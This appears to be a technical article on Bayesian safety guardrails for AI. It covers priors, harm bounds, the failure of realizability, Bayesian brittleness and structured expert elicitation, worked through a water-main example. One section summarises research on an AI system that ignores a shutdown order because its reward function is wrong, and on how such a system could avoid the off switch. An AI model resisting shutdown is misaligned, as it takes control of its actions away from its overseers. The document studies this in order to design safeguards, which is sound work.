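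Performance that degrades gradually with the error in the prior is less reassuring for rare harms than for a news site recommending articles, one of the examples in the 2021 paper. Lowering the weight of a dangerous model from 0.001 to 0.0001, and giving the difference to another model, changes the total variation distance by only 0.0009. If B is modest, the average reward hardly changes, yet the upper limit on the probability that the harm bound fails rises tenfold. If B includes the loss from a disaster, the bound on the expected loss may be too large to be useful.

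When similar problems recur, a learner can estimate the prior from earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a bandit with six arms and episodes of ten steps. A learner that spent 5,000 episodes exploring, and estimated both the arms' average rewards and the correlations between them, eventually performed nearly as well as one that knew the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower level of performance. A water company with thousands of similar mains could learn its prior in the same way, but pipes would burst during its exploratory episodes.

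### Models that data cannot tell apart

If two models give the same probability to every observation, the relative entropy between them is zero and their odds stay at the prior value. This is often harmless. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues mention one causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and another in which the reverse holds. Data can't distinguish the two models, but no decision depends on which is right.

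It matters when the models disagree about harm, as with the pair in which one model predicts that harm occurred and the other that harm was recorded. Call the true model i* and its twin i†. If the data eventually eliminate every other model, the posterior of the true one settles at

P(i*) / (P(i*) + P(i†))

Suppose the prior gave the true model a thousandth of its twin's weight. The true model's posterior then stays near 0.001 however much data arrive. A guardrail with α = 0.0001 keeps the true model, but one with α = 0.01 drops it permanently, even without unlucky data.

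Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 that a system facing two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts harm, average over them instead of picking one. This is sound advice, but because both explanations fit the data equally well, their relative posterior weights depend entirely on the prior. If they have equal prior weights and one predicts certain harm while the other predicts none, the average risk is 50%. If the one predicting harm has a thousandth of the other's prior weight, the average risk is about 0.1%.

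The 2026 design restricts such pairs to some extent. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to have the same causal mechanism as some past variable, on the grounds that the laws of nature do not change with time. This excludes a theory on which the main follows one law until today and another from tomorrow, but not the theory of a weak joint, since the joint follows the same law every night and has never been under high pressure. The researchers also note that some things, such as people's intentions, are unobservable, and that data can at best make claims about them more or less probable.

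A different kind of observation can sometimes distinguish between models that fit the existing data equally well. For example, the town could dig up the joint and look at it. Without such an observation, the prior determines which model gets more weight.

### A set that needs no estimate of P(i*)

The estimate of P(i*) enters only because the plausible set uses one number, α, for all models. The floor behind it (Proposition 4.2) is more specific, because it is δ times the true model's own prior weight. Since this floor holds whichever model is true, a guardrail can apply the test to each model separately:

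keep model i if P(i | D) ≥ δ × P(i)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting set contains the true model at all times. The highest probability of harm given by any model in the set is then an upper limit on the true probability. The prior has to give the true model positive weight, but nobody needs to know how much.

Bayes' rule shows why this works. Dividing a model's posterior by its prior gives

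P(i | D) / P(i) = P(D | i) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(D | j)

A model stays in the set if the probability it assigned to the data is at least δ times the models' prior-weighted average. The model's own prior weight cancels out, except for its small contribution to that average.

In the water-main example, this ends the disagreement between the operator and the inspector. After the month of records, the ratio of posterior to prior for the sound pipe and the weak joint is about 1.28 under the operator's prior and 1.29 under the inspector's. For the corroded pipe, it is 0.32 under both. With δ = 0.05, all three models stay in the set under both priors, and both guardrails block the action because of the 40% risk. If further leak-free months are as probable as the first, the corroded model drops out after the third month under both priors. The weak joint would still be in the set even if the operator had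 given it a prior weight of one in a million.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, proved the general result using the inverse of the ratio, which they call the prior-posterior ratio. In one example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn containing 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, the 95% sets for the two colours no longer overlapped, so the observer could conclude that most of the balls were green. When they varied the prior, a prior concentrated on the truth gave the narrowest sets, and one that put almost no weight there gave wider sets that were still valid. They suggest a uniform prior for someone with no idea of the answer.

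This is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary Bayesian credible set gives. A 95% credible set collects models until their posterior weights add up to 95%. It is usually narrower because, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains, it has to contain the true model 95% of the time only on average over the prior. If the prior is wrong, that average gives models the wrong weights. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that if the truth is one fixed value and the prior is spread over several, some false hypotheses will frequently get high posterior probabilities.

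Some Bayesian statisticians use much the same set, which they define as the values the data support and call a support set. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) shows how to limit the chance that such a set excludes the true value, even if the analyst keeps checking the data and stops whenever the result looks good. A guardrail needs this property because it uses its models before every action.

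### What a bad prior costs

With this set, a bad prior increases the number of observations needed to rule out wrong models, but the guardrail's guarantee still holds. The average in the denominator is at least P(i*) × P(D | i*), so a wrong model is certain to drop out by the time the log of the likelihood ratio against it exceeds ln(1/δ) + ln(1/P(i*)). For δ = 0.05 and P(i*) = 0.01, that is 7.6 nats, or about 760 independent observations at 0.01 nats each. For P(i*) = 0.00001, it is 14.5 nats, or about 1,450 observations. Until then, the guardrail may be more cautious than it needs to be. The plausible set with α = 0.0001 has no guarantee when P(i*) = 0.00001.

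Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, tested the idea on a harder problem, in which the unknown is a whole curve. They drew a curve from one prior and analysed noisy measurements of it with another. The ordinary posterior was confident and wrong after three measurements, and still wrong after 60. The set based on the ratio was very wide at first and narrowed as measurements accumulated. They note that data may never correct for a wrong prior when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, as a curve does. Their guarantee still requires a correct description of the measurement noise, and the user has to specify which curves are possible.

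The bigger problem for a guardrail is overcaution. Because a model's own weight cancels out, the test treats a far-fetched theory like a sensible one if they fit the data equally well. One far-fetched theory is that the main, whatever its condition, will burst the first time anyone raises the pressure. This theory fits a month of data at ordinary pressure perfectly, so it stays in the set even with a prior weight of 10⁻³⁰. If the prior covers every theory that anyone could write down, there will be a theory like this for almost every new action, and the guardrail will block all of those actions. The plausible set can at least exclude a theory because its weight is tiny, and it is always finite.

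The decisions can also be fragile even though the guarantee is robust. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always chooses a certain action if the prior gives any weight to a model in which that action is best. A tiny change in the prior can completely change what this algorithm does. A guardrail built on the ratio has the same weakness, since adding one alarming theory with a weight of one in a trillion can make it block an action it would have allowed.

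The ratio test avoids the problem of wrong weights largely by ignoring the weights where the data don't settle which model is true. This is attractive when experts can agree on a short list of serious models but not on how probable each one is. With a long list, someone still has to judge which theories are too far-fetched to include, which is itself a judgment about prior weight.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

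Learning theory has another guarantee that holds under any prior. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than it did on the sample used to train it. The user fixes a distribution P over possible predictors before seeing the data, and afterwards chooses any other distribution Q. The classical version, as *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) states it, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of size m:

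average error on new data − average error on the sample ≤ √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / [2(m − 1)] )

KL(Q‖P) is the relative entropy between Q and P. If Q puts all its probability on one predictor, it equals the logarithm of one over that predictor's prior weight. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.9 percentage points for a prior weight of 0.01, 3.6 for one in a million, and still only 6.4 for 2⁻¹⁰⁰. As with the ratio test, a bad prior makes the bound looser but still valid.

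The bound can be very loose in practice because a complicated predictor such as a neural network usually ends up far from any generic prior. According to *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), the KL term is typically the largest part of the bound and can make it vacuous. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) states that to keep the term small, the prior "must, in essence, predict the posterior".

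PAC-Bayes bounds are also less suited to a guardrail. They limit the average error over new cases drawn from the same source as the sample, but a guardrail has to evaluate one particular action, which may be unlike anything in the sample. Data from a thousand nights at ordinary pressure would give a good bound for the next ordinary night, but no bound for the first night at high pressure.

Both kinds of guarantee require someone to fix the prior without looking at the data that will later update it. If the inspector has read the month's records and lets them influence her weights, the calculation counts the same evidence twice and the guarantee no longer applies. The 2018 paper shows that PAC-Bayes bounds still hold, though more loosely, when the data helps determine the prior, provided that a differentially private procedure chooses it, meaning one whose result depends very little on any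 single data point. For a human expert, it is simpler to write down the weights before seeing the data.

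## When the true model is missing from the prior

All the harm bounds described so far need the prior to give the true model some weight, even if only one part in a trillion. A weight of zero stays zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) notes that the prior therefore limits the possibilities the posterior can cover. Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among them, is easy to violate because the true model has to be right about everything in the data, not only about harm.

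Suppose the water main has an alarm that picks up small irregularities in the flow. The engineers write down two models and give them equal weight:

| | Days with an alarm | Chance of a burst at high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 12% | 0.1% |
| Weak-joint model | 20% | 40% |
| The actual main | 10% | 40% |

The actual main has a weak joint, but the joint is unusually well sealed and rarely sets off the alarm. The records contain only alarms, and the weak-joint model is wrong about how often the alarm goes off, even though it is exactly right about the danger.

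The relative entropy between the truth and the sound model is about 0.002 nats per day, compared with about 0.037 for the weak-joint model. The log odds therefore move towards the sound model by about 0.035 nats per day on average. After a year, the odds are typically about 300,000 to 1 in favour of the sound model, and a guardrail that uses the posterior average estimates the risk at 0.1%. The more cautious methods also fail, because the plausible set with α = 0.0001 excludes the weak-joint model after about 265 days and the ratio test with δ = 0.05 excludes it after about 106.

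Comparing the sound model with the records would probably not reveal the mistake. The model predicts about 44 alarms a year and the main produces about 37, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one year out of four.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that when the true model is missing from the prior, under certain regularity conditions the posterior settles on the available model with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. In their example, a normal curve is fitted to data that may have some other shape. The posterior gets the mean and standard deviation right, but the true chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean could be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times what the normal curve gives. They concede that this case is extreme and that a moderate amount of data would expose it. A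 distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, where catastrophes come from, is more plausible and much harder to detect.

### What survives of the harm bounds

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues say that their convergence result can be adapted by replacing the true model with the models that have the lowest relative entropy. The one-line proof of the harm bound then still works, but it bounds the harm that the closest model predicts, which in the example is the sound model's 0.1%. For data that an agent collects through its own actions, they offer no substitute for the true model. The argument that W never rises on average works only if the observations come from one of the models being averaged.

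If the true model is missing from the prior, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a prior split equally between two models, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 60%, each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of a model that is wrong. With more tosses the odds will reverse, and they will keep reversing for ever. If only one of the two models predicted harm, a guardrail would keep switching between allowing and blocking the same action.

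Owhadi and colleagues point out that giving the truth even an arbitrarily small share of the prior can make a posterior converge on it when it otherwise never would. If someone added a model of the actual main, including its good seal, to the engineers' list with a weight of one in a million, it would take about 18 years of daily records, on average, for its posterior weight to match the sound model's. But the ratio test would block the action from the first day, and with 95% probability it would never drop the new model. Under that test, whether anyone thinks of the model matters much more than how much weight they give it.

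### The circularity objection

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 note on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can establish realizability without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. Someone would have to verify that at least one of the system's models describes the world correctly, in as much detail as matters for harm. For a system that works across open-ended domains, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem. The note accepts the theorems, praises Bengio and colleagues for stating the assumption openly, and regards the mathematical part of the gap as tractable in principle.

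The objection is strong for an AI system that might do almost anything. It is weaker in a narrow domain, because the harm bound limits risk even if we know only that one of ten models is right, which is much less than knowing which one. Engineers may have good grounds for thinking that they know every way a water main can fail, even if they can't tell which applies to this one. The good seal example shows that this is not quite enough, because they also have to get the alarm rates right. They could allow for errors in those rates by including many versions of the weak-joint model, with alarm rates from 5% to 25%. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI says that the world model should err on the side of covering too much where this is feasible.

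Their point that a world model makes explicit the assumptions any safety strategy needs also applies to this objection. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. The comparison with testing is fair, because a test result is informative only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. But showing that other safety strategies share the problem doesn't solve it. Making assumptions explicit helps when a reader can see what is missing. An inspector who read the engineers' two models might well ask about seals, but nobody can read through a prior that exists only as the weights of a neural network.

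The further claim that no other method could succeed where a world model fails seems too strong, because strategies differ in how much they assume. A relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure also depends on assumptions, but they are few and an engineer can test them on a bench.

Bengio and colleagues would like to derive bounds from partial explanations instead, because a complete theory of the data will usually be too large to compute with. People do something similar when they imagine what could go wrong before doing something dangerous. This approach might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything. In the example, a partial theory could include the claim that the joint is weak without specifying the alarm rate, so the alarm records would not be evidence against it.

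This is the right kind of remedy for the good seal, but it is still only on their list of open problems. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each theory, and a theory that does not specify the alarm rate does not give that probability. But if no data can ever count against a partial theory, alarming ones will accumulate and the guardrail will block everything.

### An allowance for model error

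Dalrymple and colleagues' other reply was to use (1 − ε)ⁿ as a bound on the chance of completing n steps without a model error, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 37% if ε is 0.001 and 90% if ε is 0.0001. Keeping it at 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error, and the result applies only to steps like those in the record. The first night at high pressure has no such record, so an expert has to judge ε. Reserving some prior weight for models that nobody has listed raises the same problem, because an expert has to judge how much to reserve.

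The expert also has to judge how errors at different steps are related. The formula is correct if the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε. But suppose an expert knows only that each step, taken by itself, has a 0.001 chance of error. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is then 37% if the errors are independent, zero if no two can occur together (because one is certain to happen), and 99.9% if they all occur together or not at all.

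A missing model is often closest to the last case, because the joint is either weak every night or never weak. The guarantee then hardly depends on the number of steps, but it can't exceed the expert's confidence that the list is complete. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the list is incomplete can't give a guarantee above 95%, even for one night.

The same formula answers part of the circularity objection. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* states that when realizability fails there is "no approximately-correct fallback". For near misses, there is one. Suppose the prior contains a model whose predictions for each next observation, whatever has happened before, are within ε of the true ones in total variation. For n steps, observations from the real process and from this model will then coincide with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, if one pairs them up as closely as possible.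 A guarantee that would hold with probability 1 − δ if the near miss were true therefore holds in reality, over those n steps, with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ − δ

The true probability of harm can exceed the bound only by as much as the near miss itself understates it.

A weak-joint model with an alarm rate of 10.1% has an ε of 0.001. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds for 100 days with a probability of at least 85%. The engineers' model, at 20%, has an ε of 0.1, and nothing is guaranteed after 29 days. The guarantee therefore degrades gradually, but over a long period it is useful only if the model is extremely close to the true one.

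### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues have a more disturbing result about models that are nearly right. They accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 91%. This probability hardly changes if the count of coins is slightly wrong or the fair coins are slightly biased.

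When continuous measurements are recorded finely enough, almost any standard model is provably brittle. This means that an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce any posterior conclusion the model allows, however much data there is.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, illustrate this brittleness with four measurements: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The models are a family of curves, each with its own value of a parameter θ between 0 and 1. The posterior average of θ is 0.26, close to the 0.30 that generated the data. They then cut notches in every curve with θ below 0.99, so that it drops to zero at each of the four measurements. If the notches are narrow enough, each curve is almost unchanged in total variation. But the data are impossible under all the notched curves, so the posterior moves entirely to values of θ above 0.99. With θ at 0.99, the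 original model gave a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ to four measurements as low as these.

Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody could place the notches before seeing the data, or would believe in them afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues answer that a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always uses the data to find the worst prior, the one that would change the conclusion most. Rejecting their result for that reason would mean rejecting the whole method.

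They also show that large swings do not require impossible data. In another example, the models may differ from a reference value for the probability of the data by at most a factor c in either direction, and the highest posterior estimate of the quantity of interest is

1 / (1 + 1/c²)

This is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10, however many data points there are. With c = 1, the conclusion is perfectly stable, but only because the data can't favour any model over another, so nobody learns anything. They infer that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

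Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, considered the challenge unanswered. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, replies that every real measurement has finite accuracy, so every real problem is finite, and that a sufficiently large class of priors will make any Bayesian estimate look brittle. Evans adds that inferences depend most on the prior when it conflicts with the data, which an analyst can check for. This check catches many bad priors but would probably have missed the good seal.

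Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a reassuring result about changes in the weights alone. If the models stay the same, then

change in the posterior ≤ (2 / Z) × change in the prior

where both changes are total variation distances and Z is the prior-weighted average likelihood, on a scale where no likelihood exceeds one. If Z is 0.5, a shift of 0.001 in the prior moves the posterior by at most 0.004. If Z is 0.0001, the limit is 20, which is no limit at all. Z tends to shrink as the data become more informative, so the posterior can become more sensitive to the prior just when it looks most certain.

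The two results are compatible because they use different measures of closeness. A notched curve makes nearly the same predictions as the original, but it counts as a different model, so moving all the weight from one to the other is the largest possible change in the prior. A guardrail seems able to avoid brittleness if experts fix their list of models before seeing the data, because they then cannot know where to cut the notches. A system that writes its own models to fit the data lacks this protection.

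### When the posterior avoids the best model

The posterior does not always settle on the closest available model. The law of large numbers ensures that it does when the list of models is short and the data are independent, except in ties like that of the two biased coins. It can fail to do so when the family of models is very large. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports simulations in which this happens.

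In the simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to random noise around zero. On tails, it sets both to exactly zero. The models are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The best available model is a flat line at zero, and the prior gives flat lines substantial weight. But with 100 data points, the posterior favoured complicated curves that wiggled between the points and predicted badly. In a related experiment with no upper limit on complexity, the posterior moved to ever more complicated models as the data increased.

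This happens because a mixture of bad models can assign a higher probability to the data than any single model does. The points at exactly zero are too regular for a model with constant noise, but a mixture of complicated curves happens to fit them. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant or removed the points at zero, ordinary Bayesian inference worked well.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Their method, SafeBayes, sets η from the data. Here it set η to about 0.4 and predicted much better. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) derives a similar correction by assuming only that the observed data are close to what the model would produce.

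This would delay the loss of the weak-joint model but not prevent it. With η fixed at 0.4, the plausible set would drop that model after about 660 days instead of 265. SafeBayes chooses η to improve predictions of the kind of data it already has, and the sound model predicts alarms better.

### An AI system that ignores the off switch

A missing hypothesis can also prevent humans from correcting an AI system. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) systems, which start out uncertain about what a human wants and treat the human's instructions as evidence. Earlier theorems showed that such a system does no harm on average when it departs from an instruction, provided its posterior is correct.

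In Carey's game, an unknown number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 whatever θ is. The system may infer from a shutdown order that θ is 1, but this only raises the value it assigns to the risky action, because the correct reward function is not among its hypotheses. It carries on, and the human loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected result by 2.5, while the most the human can ever gain is 2, so no way of giving instructions makes the game worth playing. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same problem.

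Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown order restores an expected gain of 0.9, as long as the system can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. If it can, and its faulty reward function favours doing so, the problem returns. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, and a design that gives the system no incentive to bypass it. For a guardrail, this means that whether a system obeys a shutdown order should not depend on the prior it uses to estimate harm.

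### Safe optimization with a wrong assumption

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often a guarantee fails when its underlying assumption is wrong. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine or medical treatment without trying any setting whose result falls below a safety threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and uses a prior over curves relating settings to results to work out which others are safe enough to try. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the true curve's "norm", which roughly measures how irregular the curve is by the standards of that prior.

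They generated a curve with a norm of 10 and ran the algorithm on it 10,000 times under each of three conditions. In the first two conditions, the theory guaranteed that at most 1% of runs would try an unsafe setting if the limit on the norm was correct.

| How the algorithm set its margin for error | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| From the true norm | 0 |
| From a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| By a common rule of thumb | 2,862 |

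Understating the norm by a factor of four thus led to more than 13 times as many unsafe runs as the theory allowed. The rule of thumb did even worse, and Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants relied on a shortcut of this kind. The correct theory was of little help to practitioners because it requires a limit on the norm, and although mathematicians understand the norm well, Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that limit from realistic knowledge of a machine or a patient. Choosing a very high limit to be safe can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point, and it isn't clear what would count as high.

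Their solution is to base safety on two limits that engineers can judge, the steepest slope the curve could have and the largest possible measurement error. If the last result was 10, the error is at most 1, the slope is at most 2 per unit and the threshold is 5, then any setting within two units of the last one is safe, because its true value is at least 10 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 5. The prior still guides the search for better settings, but a bad prior can now only slow the search. The guarantee holds with certainty if the two limits are right.

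An expert can also be wrong about a slope. A limit on the slope suits quantities that change gradually, and a joint that holds at one pressure but fails just above it would violate any modest limit. But an engineer can at least understand the question, and may know from experience whether pipes of this kind fail suddenly.

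## How structured expert elicitation works

An expert's estimate can depend a good deal on how the question is asked, so structured expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure. An analyst defines the quantity unambiguously, recruits several experts, trains them to express uncertainty as probabilities, collects their answers in a set order and combines them by a method chosen beforehand. The best-known procedures are Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and Cooke's Classical Model. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and in who decides how much each opinion counts.

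### Biases in expert judgment

People often judge quantities using mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors, or biases. One of these is anchoring, in which estimates are pulled toward whatever number comes to mind first. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes an experiment in which he asked people on his training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both.

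Availability is the tendency to think an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. Plane crashes make headlines and most car crashes don't, so people overrate the risk of flying and underrate the risk of driving. In the water-main example, this bias could affect both the inspector, who remembers the bad joints she has dug up, and the operator, who remembers years without trouble.

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow. In some studies, as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. O'Hagan notes that researchers may choose to ask about facts because they are surprising, which would make people look worse than they are. But he doubts that anyone can feel the difference between 95% and "almost sure". When he asked people for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey to Heathrow, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked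 for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were almost sure of.

People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. In a 1978 experiment that O'Hagan describes, one group divided probability among seven categories of reasons why a car might not start. A second group saw only three of those categories, plus one for all other problems, and gave the three more probability than the first group did. Experts will therefore probably reserve too little prior weight for models that nobody has listed.

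### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately. A coordinator then sends everyone the anonymous answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their own. If the answers still differ after two or more rounds, the coordinator averages them. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to sway the rest.

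Early versions of Delphi asked for single best estimates. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) object that such estimates give no indication of uncertainty, so they cannot supply a prior. The European Food Safety Authority has adapted Delphi to ask for probabilities, but O'Hagan reports that its first attempt failed. The experts never met, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

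IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate" and adds discussion among the experts to two rounds of private answers. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds. They require only that each expert can understand the questions, because age, publications and reputation poorly predict who will judge well.

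For each quantity, the experts first give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the truth is within their range. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about unusual cases before they settle on a best guess that could become an anchor. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same confidence level. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S,

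new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose the inspector thinks that a joint will fail at 10 bar, gives a range of 8 to 13, and is 60% sure that the range contains the true value. Rescaled to 90% confidence, her range becomes 7 to 14.5. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are given one.

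The experts then see everyone's ranges on a graph, under code names, and discuss why the ranges differ. The facilitator does not seek agreement. Each expert answers again in private, and the analyst separately averages the lower limits, the best guesses and the upper limits. In one example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first-round guesses were 0.5 or lower, but the remaining one was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

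The standard version of IDEA produces a best guess and a range, whereas a prior requires a probability distribution. Hemming and colleagues say that analysts can fit a distribution to the answers, but that nobody has yet tested and standardised a method.

### SHELF and the rational impartial observer

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. It brings together about four to eight experts, usually for a day. The experts read and add to a dossier of relevant evidence beforehand and review it again before answering, so that they don't rely too heavily on the cases they happen to remember. In IDEA, experts instead receive background information only after the first round, because they may anchor on the numbers in it. Guarding against one of these biases can make the other worse.

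Each expert first writes down a range outside which the true value would be very surprising. The facilitator then asks them to imagine a report that the value lies just outside this range. If they would believe the report rather than suspect a mistake, the range is too narrow. The expert next gives the median, which the value is equally likely to be above or below, and the quartiles, which split each side of the median into two equally likely parts. Anchoring should be slight because the facilitator suggests no numbers and the two ends of the range pull the median in opposite directions. The width of the final distribution depends on the quartiles, which are easier to judge than a 95% limit.

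The facilitator then reveals the answers and the experts explain their differences. A meeting risks groupthink, in which a group seeking agreement keeps to ideas that everyone finds acceptable and ends up too confident. SHELF therefore asks the experts what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all their private answers and hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to agree with one another. This imaginary observer wouldn't fully agree with any of them but would find some arguments better than others. O'Hagan writes that, in his experience, experts have always managed to settle on a distribution this way.

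In a workshop that O'Hagan ran for the UK Department of Health in 2014, five experts considered how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of them had privately given it less than 25%. O'Hagan says that someone questioned this figure and that the experts had reasons for it, but he concedes that the record omits the exchange, so readers will rightly wonder about it. The distribution they approved also gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%, which the experts thought they could ignore. That may be harmless in a forecast, but if the distribution is used as a prior, no later evidence can raise that probability above zero.

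Much depends on the facilitator, who has to draw out quiet experts, restrain talkative ones and notice when the group is more confident than its arguments justify. O'Hagan says this takes expertise in elicitation and in SHELF, but according to the SHELF website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to manage.

### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke's method, which he and colleagues first proposed in 1988, tests the experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts answer these and the questions of interest without conferring. For each quantity, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

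Good seed questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, rule out general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on it than other people and their scores on it do not predict how they will do in their own field. They describe a study of the damage invasive species have done to the Great Lakes. Its seed questions included the weight of fish landed in 2006, which appeared in official reports only after the experts had answered. For the water main, the analyst could use unpublished laboratory tests of old joints.

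The three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in the bins in roughly these proportions. The score measures how far they depart from them. Let pₖ be the stated probability of bin k and sₖ the share of the N true values that fell in it. The relative entropy between the two is

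I(s, p) = Σₖ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty bin contributes zero. If a calibrated expert answers many independent questions, chance makes 2 × N × I(s, p) vary according to a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins). The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives to a value at least as large as the expert's:

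C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2 × N × I(s, p))

Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions, and that the true values fall 3, 2, 3 and 2 in the four bins.

| Bin | Stated probability | True values | Share | Share × ln(share / stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| From 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| From 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.277 |
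| Total | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.531 |

The relative entropy is about 0.53, so the statistic is 2 × 10 × 0.53 ≈ 10.6 and the calibration score is about 0.014. A calibrated expert would do this badly about one time in 70. Five of the ten true values fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, whereas a calibrated expert would miss one on average. With only ten questions, the chi-square curve is an approximation, and here it makes the score too high. Colson and Cooke calculate directly that the probability of a calibrated expert missing five or more of ten is 0.002.

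The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, when the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. Scores from different numbers of questions are not comparable, because more questions give more evidence. If the expert in the table had missed in the same proportions over 20 questions, the score would have been 0.0001.

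Calibration alone would reward an expert who knows the usual spread of values and nothing else, so the method also scores information. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. Let rₖ be the fraction of this interval that an expert's bin k takes up. The information score is the average, over the seed questions, of

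Σₖ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

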